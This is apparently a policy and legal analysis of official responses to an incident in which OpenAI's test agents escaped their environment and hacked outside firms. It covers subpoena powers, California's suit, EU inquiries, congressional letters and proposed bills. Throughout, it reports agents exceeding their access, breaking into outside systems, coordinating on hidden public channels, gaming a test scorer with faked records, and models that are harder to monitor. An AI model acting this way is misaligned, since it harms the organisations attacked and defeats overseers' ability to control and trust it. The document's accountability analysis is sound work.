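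It would also be unfair to judge OpenAI by the rules it adopted later. For the most severe alerts, its responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule they might well have stopped the test. But American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier fault, partly because doing so would discourage repairs. They do allow it as proof that the precaution was possible, if the defendant disputes that. A Senate subcommittee does not have to follow the rules of evidence, but this rule is sensible. The subcommittee should judge OpenAI by the rule that was in force in June, which the company has not published.

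OpenAI has conceded part of the case. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post, published the same day, says "should have". The difference matters legally because "should" comes close to admitting negligence, rather than just conceding that it was possible to act. OpenAI does not admit in either phrase that anyone saw the danger and ignored it.

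The case for negligence is strong on the evidence so far. The case for recklessness is weak for the May decision, unless the team saw agents using other people's accounts. It is stronger for the 27 June decision and strongest for the restart, at least in the civil sense, because by then security staff had facts that should have alarmed a competent person. Criminal recklessness is unproven for all three decisions, since no published record shows what any decision-maker believed.

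### A worked example: the May observation and the restart

Suppose that one manager approved the restart on 7 July, knowing that agents had used a flaw to take over the store, that responders had discovered this on 5 July, and that staff had since fixed the flaw.

In one version of events, the team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May never told anyone else. The manager knew only about one takeover and the flaw behind it, which had been repaired, and concluded that the problem was over. This was careless, because the agents had controlled a machine that could connect to the internet, and somebody should have asked whether they had used it to get out. But the manager did not believe that they had or that they would, and so was at most negligent under the Model Penal Code. A civil court could still find recklessness if it thought the takeover alone made the danger obvious, though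 OpenAI would cite the repairs as evidence that nobody was indifferent.

A prosecutor also could not easily get around this problem by adding up what different employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court treated the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, but several later courts have refused to combine the knowledge of innocent employees into a guilty state of mind.

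If the team had instead reported what it saw, and the manager had read the report before approving the restart, the manager would have known that the June takeover was not a one-off. Agents had been getting onto the internet and trading messages six weeks earlier, nobody had dealt with it, and they had since found another way through the same machine. The manager would have had little reason to think that blocking the latest route would stop them from finding a third. Restarting the tests anyway, with the filters off and no one reading the agents' reasoning, would look like conscious disregard of a serious risk. Hawley's word would then be accurate under either definition.

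Even then, the manager could have a defence if the approval had depended on security staff trying to break out of the rebuilt store, and they had tried hard and failed. The manager would then have taken the risk seriously but misjudged it, which would probably be negligence rather than recklessness.

The approval for the restart, and whatever the approver had been sent, would show which version is right. They would show who made the decision, whether that person knew what had happened in May, and why they thought the repaired store would be secure. If there is no such record because the tests came back on when the store did, then nobody weighed the risk, and the criticism should be directed at whoever ran a programme of unfiltered hacking tests that could restart without anyone deciding to restart them.

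The file on the 27 June alarm may be easier to obtain than anything from May, because security teams normally log their alarms. It may also be nearly as useful, because the responders on 5 July were dealing with the same store and the same kind of test. If they opened the June file, they read two days before the tests resumed that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network.

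## What can force OpenAI to answer

OpenAI has any records that exist of who approved the July restart and what came of the June alarm, but Hawley's letter does not legally require the company to provide them. A Senate chair whose request fails can take stronger steps, but most of them require other people's agreement.

| Step | Who has to agree | What OpenAI risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for records | Hawley | Bad publicity |
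| Private briefing or interview with staff | Hawley and OpenAI | Bad publicity |
| Invitation to a public hearing | Hawley, normally with a week's notice | An empty chair on camera |
| Subpoena | Hawley and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, or a subcommittee vote | Nothing until the Senate acts to enforce it |
| Lawsuit to enforce the subpoena | The full committee, then the whole Senate | A court order, then penalties for defying the court |
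| Criminal contempt of Congress | The whole Senate, then federal prosecutors | A fine, and up to a year in prison for individuals |

### How Hawley could issue a subpoena

A subpoena is a legal order to produce records or testify. Under the rules of the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management (2025), Hawley has to notify the panel's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, before he issues one. If Kim agrees, or doesn't object within two working days, Hawley can go ahead. If Kim objects, the subcommittee, which has a Republican majority, can vote to issue it anyway. Hawley then has to tell the leaders of the full committee and wait two more working days, unless he certifies that the matter is urgent. They can use that time to press him to reconsider, but they can't veto the subpoena. If OpenAI had sent nothing by 1 October, Hawley could have had a subpoena ready about a week later.

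Democrats could delay or block a subpoena vote by staying away, because the subcommittee needs at least one of them present to do business. The *Rules of Procedure* (2025) of its parent body, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, allow a chair to poll senators individually on a subpoena instead, but any one of them can insist on a meeting. A boycott seems unlikely, since Blumenthal, a Democrat on the full committee, wrote to Altman about the breach on the same day as Hawley.

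Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the full committee, can issue a subpoena more easily. He doesn't need anyone's consent and only has to give the committee's senior Democrat 72 hours' notice.

Paul's staff can also take depositions, questioning witnesses under oath and usually in private. According to the committee's summary of its powers, *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions*, only the staff of the full committee and of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can do this. This puts Hawley at a real disadvantage, because the people who know most about the restart are probably engineers and on-call responders, who would say more in a long private session than in a few minutes of televised questions. Hawley's staff can interview them only if they agree to come. Hawley can take sworn testimony himself with no other senator present, but he would normally have to do so at a public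 hearing.

### Is this a disaster subcommittee's business?

The panel's name and expected work have little to do with testing AI models. It is called the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. When Senator Andy Kim became its senior Democrat, his office expected it to cover the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the local affairs of Washington and the census. His office's May 2026 press release, *Senator Andy Kim Statement on Future of FEMA*, still described it as the subcommittee that oversees FEMA.

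Hawley's best authority is the resolution that funds the full committee. It allows the committee "or any duly authorized subcommittee" to investigate crime that affects the nation's health, welfare and safety, and it specifically mentions computer fraud. Such an inquiry can cover any corporation's records. Breaking into another company's servers fits the resolution's description of crime fairly well. In the letter his office published, Senator Blumenthal told Altman that part of what happened "could be considered a federal crime".

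It would be hard to convict anyone at OpenAI of hacking, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. But senators can investigate without proving a crime. If the law doesn't clearly cover an attack that no person ordered, Congress has a good reason to look into it.

The connection with disasters is weaker but real. Hawley asked what would happen if agents got into banks or utilities, and FEMA would have to deal with the results of a long power cut. The subcommittee could reasonably ask how likely that is and whether OpenAI would warn anyone. It is harder to explain why a subcommittee that oversees FEMA needs OpenAI's internal messages from May.

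OpenAI's lawyers would probably focus on the words "duly authorized". In *Gojack v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a union official who had refused to answer a House subcommittee's questions. It did so because the full committee had never authorised the inquiry, as its own rules required, or given the subcommittee a clearly defined subject. The Senate committee's rules don't include the same requirement, so the case isn't an exact match. Hawley could remove most of the doubt by getting Paul either to authorise the investigation in writing or to issue the subpoena himself.

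Other panels are a more obvious fit for this subject. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations exists to conduct this sort of investigation. Hawley ran an inquiry into AI chatbots through a Judiciary subcommittee on crime (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, had written to Altman about the breach by the end of July (Ogles, 2026).

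### The need for a legislative purpose

The Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel people to give evidence because it needs information to make laws. The power therefore extends only to subjects on which Congress could legislate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court added that Congress may not expose people's affairs just for the sake of exposure. It overturned a witness's conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its investigation. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Court repeated that Congress cannot use subpoenas to do the work of police and prosecutors.

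A congressional inquiry doesn't become improper because it might uncover wrongdoing, and courts rarely look into the motives of individual members. A subpoena would be vulnerable if the subcommittee's only aim were to find OpenAI guilty, and Hawley's accusation of recklessness sounds a little like a prosecution. But the inquiry could also inform laws on who pays when an AI agent does damage and whether companies must report escapes.

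Hawley's demands would be easiest to defend if he tied each one to a possible law. For example, he could ask for the restart approval because Congress might require a named executive to sign off on tests that run without safeguards. To write that rule well, senators would need to know who, if anyone, signed off in July.

### What happens if a company defies a subpoena

OpenAI could not normally sue to block a Senate subpoena. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects members of Congress from such suits when they act within their legislative role. To challenge a subpoena, the company would have to refuse to comply, wait for the Senate to respond, and then raise its objections in court.

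Under a 1978 law, the Senate can ask the federal court in Washington to order a private company to comply with a subpoena. The full committee must first send a resolution to the Senate floor, and the Senate must pass it. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used this law against Carl Ferrer, who ran Backpage, a classified advertising site that senators were investigating over sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed him in October 2015, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to comply in August. The subcommittee published its findings the following January, more than a year after the subpoena, even though no senator had voted against going to court.

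Criminal contempt might be no faster. The Senate refers the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington, and the Justice Department maintains that it may decline to bring charges. In September 2024, in its first such vote in more than fifty years, the Senate voted unanimously to refer Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital chain, who had skipped a hearing despite a subpoena. The threat of prosecution may well frighten a chief executive, but Hawley cannot refer a case on his own.

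Most companies negotiate before it gets this far. OpenAI could reasonably ask, for example, to keep descriptions of unrepaired security flaws out of public documents. A blanket refusal would be less likely to succeed. A corporation has no Fifth Amendment right to remain silent, although individual employees do, and trade secrets do not exempt a company from a congressional subpoena.

### Ignoring the letter and answering it falsely

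Until there is a subpoena, OpenAI can ignore Hawley without committing an offence, or send him the August report as its reply. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, received a similar reply when he asked OpenAI for logs. On 31 August, the company pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post and the outside review, but did not provide the logs. His office published a complaint about the response.

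Lying to Hawley would be a crime under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement in a congressional investigation. The statement doesn't have to be made under oath or subpoena, so the law can cover a reply to a letter. A separate statute sets the same maximum sentence for corruptly obstructing an inquiry by Congress, for example by destroying documents. Testifying falsely under oath at a hearing is perjury.

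Doubts about the subcommittee's jurisdiction would give OpenAI only limited protection if it gave misleading answers. Section 1001 requires the investigation to be within a committee's or subcommittee's authority and to follow the chamber's rules. But in *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), a federal appeals court applied the obstruction statute to a House committee's inquiry that the committee had not formally authorised. If OpenAI thinks Hawley's subcommittee lacks jurisdiction, refusing to answer would be much safer than giving a misleading answer.

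If OpenAI told Hawley that no one in security had known about the message board before the breach, that would be false, because on-call responders saw it on 27 June. Anyone who signed the reply knowing this could face charges. OpenAI could instead write that the leaders handling the incident in July did not know about the board. That may be true, but it leaves out the most important fact, which is that the responders had seen it. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and many courts have applied similar reasoning to false statements. The Court thought it was up to the questioner to notice the evasion and ask again.

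Hawley should therefore worry more about carefully worded answers than about outright lies. He would do better to ask who first saw the board, when, and whom they told than whether OpenAI "knew". OpenAI also has to keep its answers consistent, because state and European officials have been asking about the same events. If it gave the Senate and California different incident counts, somebody would probably notice.

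### What the new Congress means for the inquiry

Hawley's Senate term runs until January 2031, but he could lose his chair sooner. The majority party holds the chairs, and the Senate assigns them again after the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If Republicans have the majority, his colleagues could give him the post again. If Democrats have it, Kim would be the natural successor, and Hawley would be at most the senior Republican. In that role, he could object to a subpoena but not issue one, if the current rules stayed in place.

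The inquiry would not end automatically on 3 January. Only about a third of senators face election at a time, so the Senate treats itself as a continuing body, and its committees keep working until the Senate appoints new members to them. The full committee's current authority to spend money on investigations runs until 28 February 2027.

A subpoena would survive the change of Congress better than a letter. When the Senate renewed the committee's funding in February 2025, it expressly kept the previous Congress's subpoenas in force, and it could do the same in 2027. A letter creates no legal obligation to preserve, so a new chair could send the sixteen questions again or drop them. That gives Hawley a good reason to issue a subpoena before January, even if he expects OpenAI to take months to comply.

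### What the states can compel

State attorneys general are in a stronger position than Hawley because they can generally issue subpoenas under their states' consumer-protection laws without a vote or the other political party's consent. If a company refuses to comply, they can go to a local court.

The fifteen Republican attorneys general who wrote to Altman in early August did not use that power. Their letter asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, stop its advanced hacking tests and protect whistleblowers, but did not require it to hand anything over (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). One category was complaints and recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, which should include the warnings that two employees reportedly emailed to executives. If OpenAI destroyed such records after receiving the letter, a judge could penalise it in a later lawsuit, so the letter helps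 protect evidence that Hawley also wants.

A wider group of 42 attorneys general has also pressed OpenAI. A joint letter carries political weight, but it doesn't have the legal force of a subpoena, no matter how many attorneys general sign it. Each state has to issue its own subpoena under its own law.

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. By mid-September the state was dissatisfied. Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, who was leading the investigation, said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Robertson was running for attorney general at the time, so she had a reason to sound tough. Still, her complaint shows that a subpoena can start a long argument about what the company has to produce.

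California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline, as the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office had already spent a year and a half examining the company's plans to restructure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta announced that he had secured concessions, including an agreement to prioritise safety.

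On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, thwarting the state's investigation, and creating a public nuisance, legally a harm to rights that the whole community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint mentions no internal messages among this material, and anyone trying to prove recklessness needs those most.

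Even so, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have been trivial, and OpenAI and the state may not count incidents in the same way. But it's hard to see how anyone outside the company would have learned the larger number without an official investigation. Hawley had also asked for details of other incidents, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all of them.

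OpenAI's spokesman, Pusateri, objected that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. His objection is fair about the escapes, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

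The state has yet to prove the allegations in its complaint, which is less definite about what OpenAI knew than some of its language suggests. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI could have been reckless in ignoring the signs or was at most negligent in missing them.

California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint for creating a public nuisance. In 2017, a state appeals court required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for indoor use. If judges apply the same standard to OpenAI, the state will need to find out who knew what before 7 July.

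A lawsuit gives California good tools for getting answers. During discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question named people under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds information. California's lawyers could ask for the restart approval, then spend a day or more questioning whoever signed it. They could also compare OpenAI's internal policies with what its staff did, since the complaint alleges that the company broke its own rules. Hawley's letter can't force OpenAI to hand over documents or testify.

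An order to change how OpenAI runs tests would probably affect the company more than the money the state is seeking. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could find many more violations by counting misleading statements to customers, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

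The public may have to wait a long time to see any of this evidence. Companies usually ask the judge to keep sensitive documents confidential during discovery, and a settlement could end the case before trial. But a Senate committee that obtains a document can generally publish it over the company's objections, because the Constitution protects senators' legislative work from lawsuits.

### What the European Commission could find out

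The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents broke into other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed the requests in October. She said they covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission sent them because its AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report.

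The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that one could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for unsafe conduct, or for an incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request for information. An incomplete reply to Hawley's letter carries no penalty, so OpenAI has a much stronger incentive to be thorough with the Commission.

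It is less clear that the Act covers the breach. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach because it exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption looks stronger for the research prototype behind most of the attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The Commission could argue that a company selling a powerful model has to assess the model's risks properly, including those that appear in its own laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

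If the Commission overcomes that objection, it could obtain OpenAI's risk assessments and see whether anyone had considered that agents might leave the test environment. It has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU, which could lead it to re-examine the German-language wiki. The date OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission, and any explanation of when staff first found the posts, would help show how long the company kept the incident to itself.

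## What other members of Congress asked and proposed

Between 31 July and 10 September, other members of Congress sent Altman at least six letters that cited the breach, the first of them before Hawley wrote. None came with a subpoena, so OpenAI was as free to refuse them as it was to refuse Hawley. These members asked for several things that press accounts of Hawley's letter don't mention, and some of their questions were more precise.

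### Blumenthal's seven questions

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, wrote on 9 September, the same day as Hawley, and gave Altman until 24 September to reply. His letter, which he alone signed, contained seven questions, mostly about matters that had become known since the August report (Blumenthal, 2026).

He wanted a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. Time magazine had quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI must keep some record of them, since it later told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

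Blumenthal also asked OpenAI to identify every website and other channel that the agents had used to coordinate, and to explain how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts on public sites. The researchers who found the German wiki suspected that OpenAI knew about it by June and had cut the agents off. Blumenthal cited their suspicion and asked when the company found out and why it had kept quiet. If the researchers are right, OpenAI eventually noticed the posts, and when it found out matters more than how it missed them earlier.

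He asked why OpenAI had given the outside reviewers data for such a short period and whether it had refused them anything. Most of the restrictions were already public, but OpenAI's reasons for them were not. He also asked whether OpenAI had given the reviewers data about the wiki. If officials knew about the wiki in June, they knew about it in late July, when OpenAI arranged a review that left out May and most of June. That would be awkward, but it wouldn't prove that they chose the dates to hide the wiki, because the review was about Hugging Face and the wiki probably involved different agents.

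Two of Blumenthal's questions were about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. He asked why, only weeks after the breach, OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor, and how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight. In designs of this kind, a model does more of its work by repeatedly running internal numbers through the same part of its network, and less in text that people can read. Astra is not known to have played any part in the July attack, so the questions are about whether anyone could investigate the next breach as effectively as this one.

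His last question concerned the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board on critical safety decisions. He asked when the committee learned of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of its recommendations. Responsibility extends to the board if someone told the committee about the takeover of the package store before the tests restarted on 7 July, but if its members heard nothing until after 20 July, the warnings never reached the people whose job was to assess them.

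The evidence is weak for Blumenthal's claim that the agents feared being caught and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. He cited a part of the outside review about how the agents extracted information from the trip wires in the test's automatic scorer. In that part, the agents were mostly giving up their own scores to learn how the scorer worked, not hiding from people.

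### Van Hollen's demand about Astra

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote on 10 September and set a deadline of 17 September, the shortest set by any senator. In his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, he described the letter as being about OpenAI's newly released model. The breach was one of his reasons for concern.

According to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026), he wanted OpenAI to give technical information to three federal bodies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that he wanted the agencies to have immediate access so they could assess the models' risks themselves.

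This request is sensible because the NSA has people who could judge from a technical file whether a repaired test environment would be secure. Few of a senator's staff could do that, though they can read an email about who approved a test. But the agencies might keep most of what they learned to themselves, whereas Hawley said he was seeking answers for the American people.

Van Hollen also asked what standard of risk OpenAI had applied when it approved Astra for release, whether it had evaluated the model with government agencies, and whether there had been similar incidents since the breach and the German wiki. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not prove they were safe enough to monitor. Blumenthal had only asked why the company released Astra. Van Hollen's demand is much harder to meet, because there is no agreed standard for how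 much of a model's reasoning must be readable for the model to count as safe, and OpenAI had a week to make its case.

### Other letters from the Senate

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had written in August to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he mentioned the breach alongside a new study in the journal *Science* in which researchers used AI to create new viruses. He called the hacking "a clear violation of federal law". Blumenthal wrote only that it "could be considered" a crime, which is safer wording because it would be hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

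Five Democratic senators also cited the breach in a letter to the Trump administration, which Senator Warner's office (2026) announced on 4 August. They wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as AI models become capable of such attacks. They also objected to the administration deciding case by case who could access advanced models, which they thought would push customers toward foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones.

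The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, asks for the names of the agencies and officials who evaluate the risk of AI models and decide whether companies may release or export them. The senators also asked what legal authority those officials would rely on. These are good questions for the government, and OpenAI could not have answered them.

### The House briefing request from both parties

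Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, wrote to Altman on 31 July. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), is the only one to Altman about the breach known to be signed by members of both parties.

Ogles and Ramirez made the mildest request, asking for a briefing without numbered questions or a deadline. They wanted it "as soon as possible", according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' press release, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Their main concern, which turned out to be right, was that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

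They also pointed out that the safety filters on commercial models can stop defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face found in July. Blumenthal and Casar did not mention this problem. Demanding stronger filters alone could make it worse. OpenAI might have to give some security teams a less restricted version and decide which teams to trust with it.

A briefing is a reasonable first step because engineers can explain a complicated attack and answer follow-up questions on the spot. But such briefings are usually private and produce few documents, so one would be a poor way to find out who approved the restart.

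### Casar's twenty-three questions

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, first called for a hearing in late July, in response to news that the agents had also attacked Modal Labs, a New York technology company. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, had told Reuters that OpenAI's model exploited weak code that a customer had written and was running on Modal's platform, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*.

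On 10 August Representative Casar sent Altman the most detailed letter that any member of Congress has published about the breach. All 29 signatories, including Ramirez, were House Democrats. The letter contains 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, and a request that OpenAI publish the logs (Representative Casar's office, 2026). The deadline was 24 August.

Some of the questions were soon out of date. The members described a single "AI agent" that had gone looking for test answers, but two weeks later OpenAI and the outside reviewers published a much fuller timeline involving hundreds of agents. The members also asked Altman to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" nothing similar happened again, which no company could honestly promise.

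Many of the members' other questions were very good. They asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it that it was at risk of such an incident. Seven weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had. The members also asked whether OpenAI ran its tests on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, and the August report confirmed that the company's automated monitors had not covered the hacking tests. Finally, they asked whether OpenAI believed it had found every unauthorised action by its models. The German wiki became public more than three weeks later.

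They also asked whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading how dangerous a model is and deciding what safeguards each grade needs. The members wanted to know what grade the models in the breach had received, who had assigned it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. If OpenAI had broken its own standard, a court or a subcommittee could more easily show that it had fallen far short of proper care.

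The members asked because, they wrote, OpenAI had acknowledged in February 2026 that it had no robust test of "long-range autonomy", roughly a model's ability to work by itself for a long time. That same month, according to the members, OpenAI released a model that it rated high risk for hacking, and left out some of the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework prescribed because it said the model lacked this kind of autonomy. If their account is accurate, OpenAI justified leaving out safeguards by saying the model lacked an ability that the company could not properly measure. In July, the agents kept working for days.

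Casar and his co-signers also raised incidents other than the Hugging Face breach. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had just disclosed two cases in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions involving real outside accounts and services. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had found a model using the internet after being told it had no access. These incidents involved outside testers, so the problem went beyond one badly built test environment at OpenAI.

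OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not include the logs. Representative Casar wrote again on 2 September, this time alone, and set a new deadline of 15 September. The letter listed nine groups of unanswered questions, including what had happened to the data and credentials the agents took, whether OpenAI had told law enforcement, and exactly what instructions and scoring incentives the agents had received.

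In that letter Casar made many of the arguments that Hawley would make a week later. He pointed out that agents had reached the internet on 26 May, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. "In each case, evaluations were allowed to continue," he wrote. This is slightly wrong about July, because OpenAI took the package store offline and did not restart the hacking tests until two days later. He was right to include the June alarm. Like Blumenthal, he overstated the agents' efforts to hide. He wrote that they had faked records "to avoid detection", but the reviewers had found that the fakes were aimed at the scorer.

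Representative Casar sent letters to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from his office, complains that neither company released its logs and that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions. Asking both companies was a good idea because OpenAI has complained of being singled out for a problem that its rivals share, and comparable answers from the rivals would show how far that is true.

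Casar and 18 other Democrats also urged House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to have the heads of the leading AI companies testify under oath, Common Dreams reports. Casar cannot schedule a hearing himself because Democrats are in the minority.

### How the requests compare with Hawley's

Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar's group asked 46 numbered questions in total, many of which overlap. The table compares the main requests in the letters to Altman. It leaves out Sanders' letter, which was about AI more generally.

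| | Hawley | Blumenthal | Van Hollen | Ogles and Ramirez | Casar and 28 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 September | 9 September | 10 September | 31 July | 10 August |
| Reply due | 1 October | 24 September | 17 September | No date | 24 August |
| Logs | Technical information, which could include logs | Asks whether the outside reviewers had them | Technical information for federal agencies | No | Yes, for the public |
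| Other incidents | Wants details | Wants a full list | Asks about any since the breach and the wiki | No | Wants a count for the past year |
| Outside review | Criticises its limits | Asks why OpenAI limited it | Not reported | No | Only in Casar's second letter |
| Monitoring | Wants policies on rogue AI activity | Asks about Astra | Asks about Astra | Asks how OpenAI missed the attack | Asks who or what was watching the tests |
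| Liability | Asks who is liable | No | Not reported | No | Mentions negligence, but doesn't ask who pays |

Only Casar and his co-signers asked OpenAI to publish the logs. The full logs are far too long for most readers, and publishing them would be unwise because they contain working methods of attack and probably other people's passwords. OpenAI could instead give them to a committee or federal agency in confidence and publish a version with the dangerous parts removed. It would need to explain each removal to avoid the complaint that Hawley made about the August report.

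Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar's group each described the other incidents they were asking about differently. Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue", which OpenAI could define largely as it liked. Blumenthal asked for a list of escapes that led to unauthorised activity. Casar's group listed specific behaviours, including a model using credentials it had not been issued, disabling monitoring and changing its own permissions. They also wanted separate descriptions for training, testing and everyday internal use. Their definition would include many trivial cases, but it is the hardest to evade. Under the looser definitions, OpenAI could truthfully give different members different totals.

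Hawley's letter, as CyberScoop describes it, is better suited than the others to finding out who made the decisions, because he asked for internal communications. Most of the other requests were for technical records or for explanations that OpenAI would write after the event. Blumenthal's request for the safety committee's rejected recommendations came closest to Hawley's, but those recommendations might not cover the July restart. If OpenAI complied with every letter except Hawley's, the public would know much more about the agents but might still not know who let the tests resume.

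Hawley also stands out for asking about liability, which concerns who pays for the damage. Casar's group wanted Congress to investigate OpenAI's "culpability", which concerns blame. Hugging Face presumably cares about both.

### In what sense the pressure was bipartisan

Members of both parties were worried about the breach and agreed that OpenAI had said too little, but they mostly acted separately. Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen sent three letters in two days, with three different deadlines. OpenAI responded to Hawley and Van Hollen with a single statement to the Associated Press, which referred both senators to the report the company had already published.

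Hawley and Blumenthal sent separate letters on the same day, although they had introduced a bill on AI risks together the year before. Hawley's main charge was about continuing the tests, while Blumenthal's was about concealment and Astra. It isn't obvious why they didn't put both subjects in one letter.

A joint letter would have put more pressure on OpenAI. Andy Kim would have been the most useful Democrat to sign it, because with his consent Hawley could issue a subpoena without a subcommittee vote. If both had signed, OpenAI would have known that a subpoena could follow within days if it refused.

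An advantage of the separate letters was that Van Hollen and Blumenthal could ask about Astra while it was new, and Casar's earlier letter could include technical detail that a joint letter might have lost. Members who have to agree on a text tend to be polite and ask for very little, as Ogles and Ramirez did in their letter.

### The bills

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

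The Act would probably have made no difference in July, because nobody connected the attack with OpenAI until the day after the company stopped the tests itself. Officials can't shut down a model they don't know is out of control, so the power would work only alongside a duty to report escapes. The break-in at one startup might also not have counted as endangering the economy. The Act would be more useful in a longer emergency, if a company knew its model was causing harm but hesitated to switch off a product customers were paying for.

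At the same time, six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security. The audit requirement addresses a weakness of the outside review, which depended on OpenAI's invitation. Auditors should be freer to criticise a company that is legally required to admit them, though less so if the company can choose and pay them.

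How much audits would have helped depends on what the auditors examined. Auditors who looked only at the models would have missed the package store's shared login and internet connection. A competent auditor inspecting OpenAI's test environment could well have objected to both, even without finding the unknown flaws in the software.

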